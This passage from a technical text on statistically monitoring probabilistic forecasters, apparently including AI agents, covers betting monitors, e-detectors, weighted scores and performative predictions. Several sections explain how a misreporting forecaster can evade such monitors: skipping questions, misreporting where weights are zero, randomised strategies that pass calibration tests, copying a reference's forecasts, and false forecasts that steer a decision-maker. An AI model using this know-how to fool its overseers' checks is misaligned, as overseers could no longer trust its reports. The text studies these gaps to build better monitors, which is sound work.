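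Suppose the agent moves left or right at random with equal probability. It slips on 5% of its steps to the right and 45% of its steps to the left, so its overall slip rate is 25%, as forecast. The Brier loss takes only two values, one for a success and one for a slip, so the sequence of losses has the same distribution as it would if the model were correct. A sound monitor that reads only the losses will therefore raise an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, however long it runs.

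If the monitor labels outcomes by direction, the errors no longer cancel in a simple count. Let $y=1$ mean that the agent moves right. The forecasts are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45, so both forecasts are too low. Over 100 steps the forecasts add up to 50 moves to the right, but about 70 occur, which gives $Z_\xi\approx4.6$. The Brier excess misses this surplus because it weights outcomes by −0.5 at a forecast of 0.75 and by +0.5 at 0.25. The surplus of 0.2 therefore adds −0.1 in one case and +0.1 in the other, and these cancel. Every scoring rule that treats an event and its opposite alike has this defect. The asymmetric rule $(p-y)^2+y$ detects the surplus, with an average excess of +0.2.

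Kurečka and colleagues also studied a version in which the agent steps left 90% of the time, on a line of 13 cells, with a tolerance of 0.10 around each forecast. Slips now happen on 41% of steps, above the model's maximum of 35%, so the scores contain some evidence. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$.

| What the bets depend on | Best fixed parameters | Parameters learned during the run |
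|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 | — |
| Stated probability and coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| Brier score | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each cell and action separately | — | 2,100 |

The Brier monitor doesn't make the best use of its information. The best bets that depend only on stated probabilities would take about 380 steps, which is still almost three times as long as bets that use the true probabilities. The monitor that treats each cell and action separately has all the information it needs, but it has to learn the effect of the same wind separately in every cell. With coordinates, the monitor can represent the error directly, because the true probability is the stated one plus 0.2 for the cell on the right and minus 0.2 for the cell on the left.

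The choice of what to monitor can therefore matter more than the amount of data. But someone has to suspect before monitoring begins that direction is relevant. A monitor that averages the wealth of several betting rules can test for several suspected errors at once, but it doesn't cover errors that nobody thought of.

Whether misreports cancel out can also depend on the scoring rule. If the true probability is always 0.8 and a forecaster reports 0.7 twice as often as 0.9, the average Brier excess is zero, because two excesses of −0.04 offset one of +0.08. The average logarithmic excess is +0.017, which would take roughly 5,000 outcomes to detect. A monitor that bets only on the 0.9 forecasts needs about 70 of them, which takes about 200 outcomes.

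### Misreporting that starts late

A monitor can miss misreporting that follows a good record. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.9, and the true probability is 0.9 for the first 1,000 outcomes and 0.6 after that.

After $m$ wrong forecasts, the total excess of the loss over the self-expected score is about $0.24m$. The running-average monitor raises an alarm when this total exceeds a threshold, the half-width of its interval multiplied by the number of outcomes. The honest forecasts add nothing to the total, but they have already raised the accumulated squared deviation $V$ to 57.6, which raises the threshold. The alarm comes after 217 wrong forecasts, when $V$ is about 101 and the total is about 52. It would have come after 116 outcomes if the forecasts had been wrong from the start.

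A simple betting monitor has a worse problem, because it loses money while the forecaster is honest. With $c=1$, its wealth shrinks by about 2% per outcome and falls to a billionth of a unit after 1,000 outcomes. It has to win this back before it can raise an alarm, so its delay grows in proportion to the length of the honest period. The running-average monitor's delay grows roughly with the square root of that length.

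The obvious remedy is to keep starting again with fresh money. Unlimited restarts destroy the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm, but a different guarantee survives, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show. Let $e_t$ be the payoff of a fair bet in round $t$. They consider two ways of restarting, both starting from $M_0=0$:

$$M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_t=e_t\,\max(M_{t-1},1).$$

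The first, called Shiryaev–Roberts, adds one unit of money in every round. The second, called CUSUM, tops its wealth up to one unit whenever it has fallen below that, so its wealth never exceeds the first's. Both are named after older procedures for detecting changes.

By round $t$ the first bettor has paid in $t$ units, and fair bets can't be expected to increase them. If the forecaster is honest, then at any stopping time $\tau$

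$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau].$$

Shin and colleagues call any non-negative process with this property an *e-detector*. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at time $N$, when $M$ first reaches a threshold $A$. If the forecaster is honest, then $A\le E[M_N]\le E[N]$, so the expected time to the first false alarm is at least $A$ outcomes. Statisticians call this expected time the average run length.

This is a much weaker guarantee than soundness, because an e-detector may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A threshold of 20 would allow a false alarm every 20 outcomes on average, so the threshold has to be far higher. In an example about the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, Shin and colleagues used 1,000, which is more than the number of games in ten regular seasons. Their detector signalled an improvement in the team's points difference during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron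 James returned.

The same inequality, applied at the first alarm or after $n$ outcomes, whichever comes first, also shows that the probability of a false alarm within $n$ outcomes is at most $n/A$. With a threshold of $A = 200{,}000$, that probability is at most 5% over the first 10,000 outcomes.

A monitor can also preserve full soundness by splitting its starting money among wealth processes that start betting at different times. It gives a share $1/(k(k+1))$ to the process that starts at outcome $k$, and holds that share as cash until then. The shares add up to 1, so the total wealth is still a test supermartingale. A process that starts late has little money, but its disadvantage in log wealth grows only logarithmically with its starting time.

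The next table compares these methods for the forecaster who says 0.9. It uses the earlier pair of bets, with $c=1$ and $c=-1$, and assumes that outcomes occur at their true frequencies. The figures in the last two rows are upper limits because they ignore any wealth from other restarts.

| Monitor | Wrong from the start | After 1,000 honest forecasts | After 10,000 honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
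| Running-average interval, 5% level | 116 | 217 | 503 |
| Pair of bets, 5% level | 23 | 147 | 1,270 |
| Pair of bets with rationed money, 5% level | 27 | 105 | 133 |
| E-detector with threshold 1,000 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The e-detector's delay does not depend on how long the forecaster was honest, but it might raise ten false alarms over 10,000 honest outcomes. Raising its threshold to 200,000 lengthens the delay to 78 outcomes. Rationed bets are the natural choice if an alarm is meant to settle whether the forecaster was ever misaligned. An e-detector suits a monitor that can investigate each alarm and then continue monitoring.

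These methods are easy to apply here because the forecasts define "no change". If the climate shifts and the forecasts shift with it, the bets remain fair. Detecting a change is harder when nobody knows the original distribution. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method based on confidence sequences for that case, and *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops detectors with either type of guarantee.

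### Rare but costly misreports

An average weights every forecast equally, so an error in a rare and dangerous situation may hardly affect it. Suppose a forecaster always reports 0.9, which is correct except in a critical state that comes up 1% of the time, where the true probability is 0.6. The average excess is 0.0024, and the running-average monitor would need about 204,000 outcomes to raise an alarm. A monitor that scored only the critical state would need 116 visits to it, which would take about 11,600 outcomes in total.

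The weighted alignment monitor of Henzinger and colleagues makes this possible. Before each outcome, the user's rule assigns a weight $a_i$ to the forecast and a weight $b_i(x)$ to each possible outcome $x$, based on the history. The monitor then estimates the expected value behind the weighted average

$$F_t=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^t a_i\,S_{b_i}(p_i,x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^t a_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the outcome that occurs. The weighted score is

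$$S_b(p,x)=b(x)\,S(p^b,x),\qquad p^b(x)=\frac{b(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}b(x')\,p(x')}.$$

The rescaling from $p$ to $p^b$ keeps the score proper. If $q$ is the true distribution, the expected weighted loss equals the expected ordinary loss of $p^b$ under $q^b$, multiplied by a factor that the forecaster can't influence. The expected weighted loss is therefore lowest when $p^b=q^b$, which means $p=q$ if all the weights are positive.

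A score that gives some outcomes zero weight can miss misreporting. If only failures count, the rescaled forecast of failure is 1 whatever positive probability the forecaster stated, so all such forecasts get the same score. Small positive weights avoid this. With weights of 1 for failure and 0.05 for success, a stated failure probability of 1% becomes 17%, and a true probability of 10% becomes 69%. The expected penalty for stating 1% when the true probability is 10% is then 0.039, about five times the ordinary Brier penalty of 0.0081.

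Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the monitor with two small examples. In the first, a bank grants 70% of loan applications from one group and 40% from another, and the user cares only about the difference between these rates. The weights are 1 when an applicant from either group is waiting for a decision and 0 otherwise. The model is right about the bank's decisions but wrong about who applies and who repays. The ordinary monitor detects that the model differs from the real system, while the weighted monitor correctly finds no discrepancy relevant to the user.

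In the second example, which concerns safety, the model predicts a 90% chance that the system reaches a group of states it never leaves, where it is safe forever. The real system can leave the group, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero. It also has an unexpected but harmless transition within the group. The weights emphasise forecasts made inside the group and outcomes that leave it, and in an example run the weighted monitor detected the discrepancy sooner than the ordinary one.

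The intervals narrowed more slowly in both examples, partly because the half-width is divided by the total weight instead of the number of outcomes. By the stated loan probabilities, only about 30% of steps start with an applicant waiting for a decision. The published algorithm also compares each weighted loss with the running mean even when the weight is zero, so irrelevant steps add to the accumulated deviation. In the loan example with the Brier score, this roughly doubles the width of the interval in a long run. The monitor can avoid this by skipping those steps, because it knows the weights before the outcomes.

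Weighting also makes the monitor miss any misreport where the weight is zero, so a forecaster who knows the weights can misreport there undetected. The loan monitor, for example, would miss any misstatement about repayments, however large.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Many forecasting platforms let users choose which questions to forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a user judged on their average Brier score then gains by avoiding uncertain questions, even when they know the true probabilities.

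Suppose the forecaster's current average loss is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below one half. An honest forecast on a question with true probability $q$ has an expected loss of $q(1-q)$, so answering raises the average in expectation whenever $q$ lies between $p$ and $1-p$. If the average loss is 0.16, the forecaster should skip questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80% to keep that average low.

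If the average loss is $b^2$, any forecast between $b$ and $1-b$ is certain to make it worse, because the forecast's own loss exceeds $b^2$ whichever way the question resolves. With the same average of 0.16, this applies to any forecast between 40% and 60%.

Skipping questions also strengthens the incentive to skip more. If a perfect forecaster answers every question in a set whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is 0.167. Skipping the questions with expected scores worse than that lowers the average to 0.091, even though the forecaster's knowledge hasn't changed. More questions are then worse than the average, and skipping those lowers it to 0.047.

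Forecasters scored by their average lead over a crowd can still benefit from skipping questions. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen note that good forecasters have a much larger average lead than that, so answering the question would lower their average. Using the total lead instead removes this incentive, because any question with a positive expected gain raises the expected total.

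But a total of relative scores rewards copying. Suppose two other forecasters say 40% and 80%, and someone who knows nothing about the event reports their average, 60%. If the event happens, the copier's loss is 0.16 and the others average 0.20. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.40. Either way, the copier beats the others' average by 0.04, which is the variance of their forecasts. A forecaster can also improve a relative score by making the crowd worse, for example by using puppet accounts to forecast badly on the same questions.

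The self-expected benchmark removes the honest forecaster's incentive to skip questions, because the forecaster's expected excess is zero whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.99. The choice of questions doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee either, as long as the forecaster chooses them before getting any information about the outcomes that its forecasts leave out.

However, a misaligned forecaster can still benefit by avoiding an alarm. One who is overconfident about elections but accurate about sport can answer only questions about sport, or say 50% on every election. The record then doesn't show how good the election forecasts would have been. To prevent this, the monitor has to choose the questions and require an answer to each. It also needs a test other than the excess to check forecasts of 50%.

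### Passing without knowledge

A forecaster who knows how the monitor bets may be able to pass without knowing anything about the events. Any bet that averages exactly 1 under the forecast can be written as

$$e(y)=1+s(p)\,(y-p),$$

where the stake $s(p)$ may also depend on the history. Suppose the stake changes continuously with the forecast. If it is zero at some $p$, the forecaster states that $p$ and the payoff is 1 whatever happens. If the stake is positive for every $p$, the forecaster says 1, and since $y-1$ is never positive the monitor can't gain. If it is negative for every $p$, the forecaster says 0. A continuous stake that is neither always positive nor always negative must be zero somewhere, so these cases cover everything. The monitor's wealth never rises, whatever the weather does.

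This does limited damage, because the forecaster can pass only by accounting for every pattern that the monitor can exploit. If the monitor fixes a rival probability $r_t$ before the forecaster reports, the forecaster can pass by stating $r_t$, but $r_t$ is the monitor's best estimate and already reflects those patterns. For example, if $r_t$ takes account of rain's tendency to follow rain, a forecaster that states $r_t$ does too.

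A forecaster needs a randomised strategy to guarantee passing a calibration test, because the test sorts forecasts into bins and a small change can move a forecast into a different bin. Suppose it always rains after a forecast below 50% and never after any other forecast. Then no predictable forecaster can be calibrated. Foster and Vohra's 1998 theorem avoids this by letting the forecaster draw each forecast at random. The outcome may depend on the history and on the forecaster's method, but not on that round's draw.

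A version by Foster and Hart shows how this can work. For each permitted forecast, the forecaster tracks how often the event has followed it. If no forecast is close enough to its own past frequency, the forecaster randomises between neighbouring ones so that their errors offset each other. Let $D$ be a finite list of forecasts such that every probability is within $\delta$ of one of them. For binary outcomes the expected calibration score, the mean squared error of the bins, is then at most

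$$\delta^2+|D|\,\frac{\ln t+1}{t}$$

after $t$ outcomes. With ten forecasts from 5% to 95%, this is about 0.004 after 100,000 outcomes, a typical error of six percentage points. It holds for every sequence of weather. Changing the scoring rule offers no protection in the long run, because Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper rule.

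In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test with a fixed end date that a truthful expert is likely to pass. He treated the test as a game between the forecaster and nature.

1. Suppose nature draws $n$ outcomes from some probability law, and the forecaster knows the law. By stating the true conditional probabilities, the forecaster passes a 5% test with probability at least 95%.
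2. So for every law that nature might use, the forecaster has a reply that passes with probability at least 95%.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory lets us reverse the order. There is a single randomised strategy, chosen without knowing the law, that passes with probability at least 95%, or as near to it as we like, on every sequence of outcomes.

In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni studied tests with no end date. They assumed that a rejection depends only on predictions for dates up to the rejection, which is true of any alarm from an online monitor. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) summarises this work and a related result by Shmaya as showing that a forecaster can manipulate every sequential test of a single potential expert. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the literature under the name "strategic hypothesis testing".

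These theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test and can work out the winning strategy. They don't show that the calculation is feasible, and for a complicated monitor it may not be. Keeping the chosen test secret helps only if the forecaster doesn't know which tests the monitor might be using. If the monitor picks a test at random from a list the forecaster knows, the same argument applies to the probability of passing, averaged over the random choice of test.

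Some tests can't be manipulated in the long run. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no random choice of theory can reliably pass. The expert must submit a complete theory at the start, including its predictions after events that never happen. An online monitor can't use such a test because it receives only one forecast at a time. Even with a complete theory, the minimax argument applies up to any fixed date, so an ignorant expert can delay rejection for as long as they like.

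### Tests with a second forecaster

Comparing a forecaster with a better-informed one can reveal what a test of the first alone would miss. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether the chance of rain is 80% or 20%. One forecaster sees the coin, and the other doesn't and says 50% every day. Given what the uninformed forecaster knows, 50% is correct, and the rain record alone looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so no sound test of that forecaster alone can be expected to reject it. Once the informed forecaster's forecasts are available, it is easy to see that they predict rain better.

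Feinberg and Stewart propose a *cross-calibration* test, which sorts the days by both forecasts at once. On days when one forecaster says 50% and the other says 80%, it rains about 80% of the time, so the first forecaster fails. More generally, two forecasters who disagree substantially on infinitely many days can't both pass, because the frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts.

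In this set-up, the forecasters announce intervals of probability simultaneously and see each other's forecasts only afterwards. A forecaster who knows the true conditional probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. When such an expert is present, a false expert fails with probability 1, except when the true law belongs to a "category one" set, which is small in a topological sense but need not be improbable. This set contains the laws that the false expert's forecasts happen to stay close to.

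If both experts are false, a stricter version of the test prevents them from both passing, except on a small set of outcome sequences, but it also fails some true experts. The main results are for unlimited records. Feinberg and Stewart derive versions for finite records, but the time needed depends on the unknown true law and on the false expert's strategy.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein published another comparison in 2008, based on how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. The betting argument explains why it works. If one forecaster states the true probabilities, using the other's forecasts to bet against them is a fair bet. By Ville's inequality, the bettor's wealth then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however cleverly the ignorant forecaster chooses its forecasts. But a bet against the ignorant forecaster that uses the true probabilities grows whenever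 the two sets of forecasts differ. In the coin example, it would reach 20 after about 16 days.

Scoring worse than a better-informed reference does not show that the forecaster misused its own information. Two equally ignorant forecasters may also look equally good.

### Copying the reference

The comparison also depends on the forecaster not seeing the reference's current forecast before giving its own. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster who sees it first can do at least as well as the reference in the long run, without knowing anything about the weather. They call this strategy *calibeating* because it beats the reference's Brier score by the amount of the reference's calibration score.

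Their simplest procedure replaces each of the reference's forecasts with the past frequency of rain on days when the reference made the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days that the reference rated at 70%, the copier says 40% the next time the reference says 70%. For binary outcomes and a reference that uses $k$ different forecasts, the copier's average Brier loss after $t$ days is at most

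$$\text{refinement score of the reference}+k\,\frac{\ln t+1}{t}.$$

This holds for every sequence of outcomes and reference forecasts, even if the weather isn't stable. Since the reference's loss is its refinement score plus its calibration score, the copier's loss eventually falls below the reference's if the reference remains miscalibrated, and matches it if the reference is calibrated.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and the reference forecasts 70% and 30%. The reference's expected loss is 0.17. The copier's approaches 0.16, the lowest possible, even if it never learns what distinguishes the two groups of days. A monitor comparing them would correctly find that the copier forecasts better. By then the copier's forecasts are close to the true probabilities, so the copier is hardly misaligned. But the monitor would miss that the copier's ability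 to tell the two groups apart comes entirely from the reference, and would disappear if the reference stopped forecasting.

A copier can also protect itself against other tests. The simple procedure is not always calibrated, but Foster and Hart give a randomised version that is, and other versions that calibeat several references at once. Their later work shows that calibeating a reference under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating it under the spherical score. But the simple procedure works for every proper rule whose losses change smoothly enough with the forecast, including the spherical score, so switching to that score would not expose the copier. Collecting sealed forecasts simultaneously would remove the copier's advantage.

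The monitor can use the same trick against the forecaster. Its rival probability is the past frequency of the event after each stated probability, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to each bin so that the rival is never 0 or 1. Errors in different bins then can't cancel. Both bins provide evidence against the forecaster who mixes 0.7 and 0.9 when the truth is 0.8. On the windy line, with outcomes labelled by direction and exact forecasts, the rivals approach 0.95 and 0.45, and the monitor raises the alarm after about 60 steps. But the method finds no evidence against a forecaster who says 50% every day when half the days are wet, because the only bin is perfectly calibrated.

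## What an alarm shows about the forecaster

When a sound monitor with an error level of 5% raises an alarm, either at least one forecast so far differed from the true conditional probability of its outcome, or every forecast was correct and an event with a probability of at most 5% occurred. The alarm doesn't identify which forecasts were wrong, and it applies only to past forecasts. Henzinger and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the environment, a model's record shows how well it has done so far but little about its overall alignment.

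### The probability that the forecaster is aligned

The 5% limits how often an aligned forecaster sets off an alarm. The probability that a forecaster is aligned, given an alarm, also depends on how common misaligned forecasters are and how often the monitor detects them.

Suppose a firm monitors 1,000 forecasters for a year, and the monitor raises an alarm for 5% of the aligned ones and 80% of the misaligned ones.

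| Aligned forecasters | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 990 | about 50 | 8 | 86% |

The 5% is an upper limit, and many monitors raise false alarms less often. If only 1% of aligned forecasters set off an alarm, the share of alarms in the middle row that are false falls to 10%.

A betting monitor's wealth is more informative than the alarm alone. When every bet averages exactly 1 under the forecast, the wealth is a likelihood ratio, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds in favour of the monitor's rival probabilities. If either the forecaster or the rival must be right, and the forecaster was initially nine times as likely to be, a wealth of 20 leaves a 31% chance that the forecaster is right, and a wealth of 171 reduces that chance to 5%.

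### Four explanations for the same record

Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 every day, but the record shows the event on only 60% of days. The forecaster may not know how to forecast this event. The world may have changed since 0.9 was correct. Someone may have recorded the outcomes wrongly. Or the forecaster may believe 0.6 and say 0.9. All four explanations can produce the same forecasts and recorded outcomes, so no scoring rule can distinguish them from that record alone.

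Recording errors are the easiest to check for, by comparing a random sample of outcomes with another source. They usually look like overconfidence, because random errors pull the recorded frequency towards one half. If a forecaster correctly says 0.99 and the record is wrong 2% of the time, the event appears to happen about 97% of the time. The fastest monitor would then raise an alarm after about 240 outcomes.

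The timing of the evidence can suggest that the world has changed, but the forecaster may also be partly at fault. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) monitored models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The evidence against the models came in distinct episodes. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, tended to be overconfident and failed most clearly during the global financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change in inflation, were generally well calibrated over the whole period, so the crises alone don't explain the failures of the more elaborate, overconfident models.

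A forecaster can allow for change in advance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the probability of an event has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6. If the event then fails to occur three times in a row, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a drop to 39%, and the correct forecast is 0.78. A forecaster who still says 0.9 is misaligned, even though 0.9 was nearly right three outcomes earlier.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

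Ignorance can mean that a forecaster lacks the relevant facts or that it draws the wrong conclusion from them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, separate these problems for an AI agent that searches dated news articles and then forecasts events. For a yes-or-no question, let $q$ be the best forecast from all the articles available on that date, $h$ the best forecast from the articles the agent found, and $p$ the forecast it reports. The expected Brier loss caused by the agent's shortcomings is then

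$$E[(q-p)^2] = \underbrace{E[(q-h)^2]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{E[(h-p)^2]}_{\text{reporting gap}}.$$

The two parts add up because $h$ is the average of $q$ over all situations in which the agent would have found the same articles. The paper proves the corresponding result for every strictly proper score with finite expected values, provided the outcome doesn't leak into the agent's material.

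Suppose the agent misses an article that would put the probability at 0.9 in half of all cases and at 0.5 in the rest. The best forecast without the article is 0.7, but the agent says 0.8. The information gap is $0.2^2=0.04$ and the reporting gap is $0.1^2=0.01$. A monitor that uses only forecasts and outcomes can detect the reporting gap, because events forecast at 0.8 happen 70% of the time. If the agent said 0.7, this monitor would detect no problem, but the information gap would still be 0.04.

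To find out which gap their training had reduced, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent found before and after training. They gave both sets to the untrained and trained models, without letting either search further. The table shows the average losses over 230 events, on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale because many questions had more than two possible answers.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
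|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles reduced the loss by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles reduced it by about 0.06. Two unrelated language models also forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, so the benefit wasn't specific to the model that chose them. The experiment compares two agents but doesn't measure how large either gap still is, because nobody knows $q$ or $h$.

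A reporting gap also doesn't show that the agent lied. The agent may have weighed the articles badly and honestly reported its conclusion, or reached the right conclusion and reported something else. The gap includes both errors because $h$ is the best possible conclusion from the articles, and the agent's actual belief does not appear in the formula.

Training can also create a reporting gap, even when the reward is a proper score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, samples several forecasts for the same question and compares their rewards. Its standard form divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the sampled forecasts cluster closely around it. Their Brier losses vary 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the standard deviation gives too little influence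 to the cases where it doesn't. By the paper's formula, training then pushes the forecast towards 0.84, and this target rises as the forecasts rise. In the paper's experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the top-rated answer was correct.

An investigator needs evidence beyond scores to explain an alarm. A log of what the forecaster read shows whether the forecaster had the relevant fact. If it didn't, the investigator can supply the fact and ask similar questions. If the forecasts become accurate, the problem was missing information. If they don't, the investigator can give the same material to another forecaster to see whether it supports a better forecast. To show that the forecaster's report differs from its belief, the investigator needs separate evidence of the belief, such as private notes, bets the forecaster has accepted,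 or different answers to the same question under different rewards.

### When the monitor knows more than the forecaster

A forecaster that uses its information perfectly can still set off an alarm if the monitor bets using information the forecaster lacked. Suppose a machine runs hot on a random quarter of its cycles. It fails on 28% of hot cycles and 4% of the others, or 10% overall. A forecaster without access to the temperature sensor forecasts 10% every time, which is calibrated and the best forecast possible without the sensor. But a monitor that reads the sensor before each cycle can use 28% and 4% as rival probabilities, and would typically raise an alarm after about 59 cycles.

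The alarm correctly shows that the failure probability, given the temperature, is not 10%. It doesn't show that the forecaster misused what it knew. To test that, the null hypothesis must be

$$P(y_t=1\mid I_t,\,p_t)=p_t,$$

where $I_t$ contains only facts that the forecaster had when it made the forecast. The monitor's bets may depend only on $I_t$ and $p_t$. The monitor may safely know less than the forecaster, as with the meteorologist's satellite images.

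Calibration is therefore a weak requirement. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the correct probability given some set of information, which may be very small. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that more information lowers the expected loss of a correct forecast unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. The sensor reduces the minimum expected Brier loss from 0.090 to 0.079. A maintenance crew that has the sensor may reasonably demand forecasts that use it. In that case the monitor should base its bets on the temperature, and an alarm means that the forecasts are inadequate for the crew, whoever is at fault.

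Extra information can also distort the evidence if someone uses it to decide when to stop. Suppose the monitor ignores the sensor and uses a bet that pays 2 if the machine fails and 8/9 if it doesn't, which is fair at 10%. On a hot cycle the average payoff is 1.2. If someone watches the sensor and stops the monitor just before the first cool cycle, the expected wealth is $0.75/(1-0.25\times1.2)=1.07$, although a fair bet should give at most 1.

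Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show a larger distortion in a test of whether coin tosses are independent with a constant bias. The wealth in their test is fair only to someone who sees only a summary of the tosses. They stopped the test when the tosses themselves showed five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 simulations in which the hypothesis was true, the average wealth when the test stopped was 1.39.

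An alarm at a wealth of 20 remains sound in both examples, because Ville's inequality covers the whole run and doesn't depend on why someone stops watching. But the wealth at the chosen moment can't be treated as fair evidence, for instance by averaging it with another monitor's wealth. Choe and Ramdas fix this with functions called adjusters, which discount the wealth enough to make it valid for someone with the extra information.

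### Forecasts that influence outcomes

The limit on false alarms still holds when announcing a forecast changes the outcome's probability, but an alarm, or its absence, means something different. Let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces $p$. The forecast is correct if $f(p)=p$.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

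$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling. The table compares them with a forecast of 1.

| Forecast | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected Brier loss | Self-expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0 |

A forecast of 0.9 makes a run nine times as likely as a forecast of 0.1 does. But both forecasts have the same low expected loss, and a sound monitor would have no evidence against either. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are harmless.

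The Brier score also rewards dishonesty here. A forecast of 1 is false, but it has the lowest expected loss because it makes the run easier to predict. If the same situation recurs and the forecaster keeps forecasting 1, the monitor will detect the dishonesty the first time no run follows, after about 19 forecasts on average.

This problem extends beyond the example. Near a self-fulfilling forecast, a small increase in $p$ changes the expected Brier loss at the rate $f'(p)(1-2p)$. The rate is zero only if the forecast is 0.5 or a small change in it has no influence. Otherwise, the forecaster can lower its expected loss by moving the forecast slightly in one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can reward a false forecast in this way, even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds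 that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

The gain from misreporting is limited when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. If changing the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the true probability by more than 1 point, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is within 5 points of the resulting probability. For yes-or-no questions with bounded influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make this error as small as desired. They prove this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

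A useful forecaster can also set off an alarm by influencing the outcome. Suppose it warns of a 90% chance of an outbreak, and officials respond with measures that reduce the chance to 10%. Two such warnings without an outbreak are enough to raise the value of a well-chosen bet above 20. The alarm correctly shows that 90% was not the probability after the warning, but 90% might have been right if nobody had acted.

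A conditional forecast avoids this ambiguity by giving one probability for each possible response, such as the chance of an outbreak with and without the measures. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The probability of the outcome given the response then doesn't depend on the forecast, so a correct forecast always exists.

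However, an ordinary proper score may reward a false conditional forecast. In an example from the paper, a project succeeds with probability 0.5 under plan A and 0.25 under plan B, and a manager chooses whichever plan has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the manager to choose A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead forecasts 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the manager chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The monitor can't detect the lie, because the manager never tries plan A and the forecast for B is correct.

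Honesty becomes optimal again if the forecast affects the outcome only through the plan, every plan has a positive probability of being chosen, and the scorer divides each loss by the probability that the manager would choose that plan. Suppose the manager follows the forecast 90% of the time and picks the other plan 10% of the time. Lying still lowers the expected loss from 0.244 to 0.203 if the scorer doesn't divide. Dividing makes each plan contribute its full expected loss, however rarely the manager picks it, and lying then raises the total from 0.438 to 0.528. The scorer needs to know the choice probabilities to do the division.

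If several outcomes follow the same forecast, the scorer can instead estimate the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimate, which for one plan with $n$ outcomes and an observed success rate of $\hat p$ is

$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

A forecaster that minimises this estimate gains nothing by steering the manager towards a more predictable plan, because the difficulty of the event no longer affects the score. It has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about the untried plan.

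When the manager always follows the forecaster's advice, a scoring rule that never rewards bad advice can strictly reward accuracy only about the expected benefit of the recommended action, as Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules*. It cannot strictly reward accuracy about other features of the outcome, such as the variance of the benefit. If it did, the forecaster could raise its score by recommending a bad but predictable action.

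### Small errors and tolerance bands

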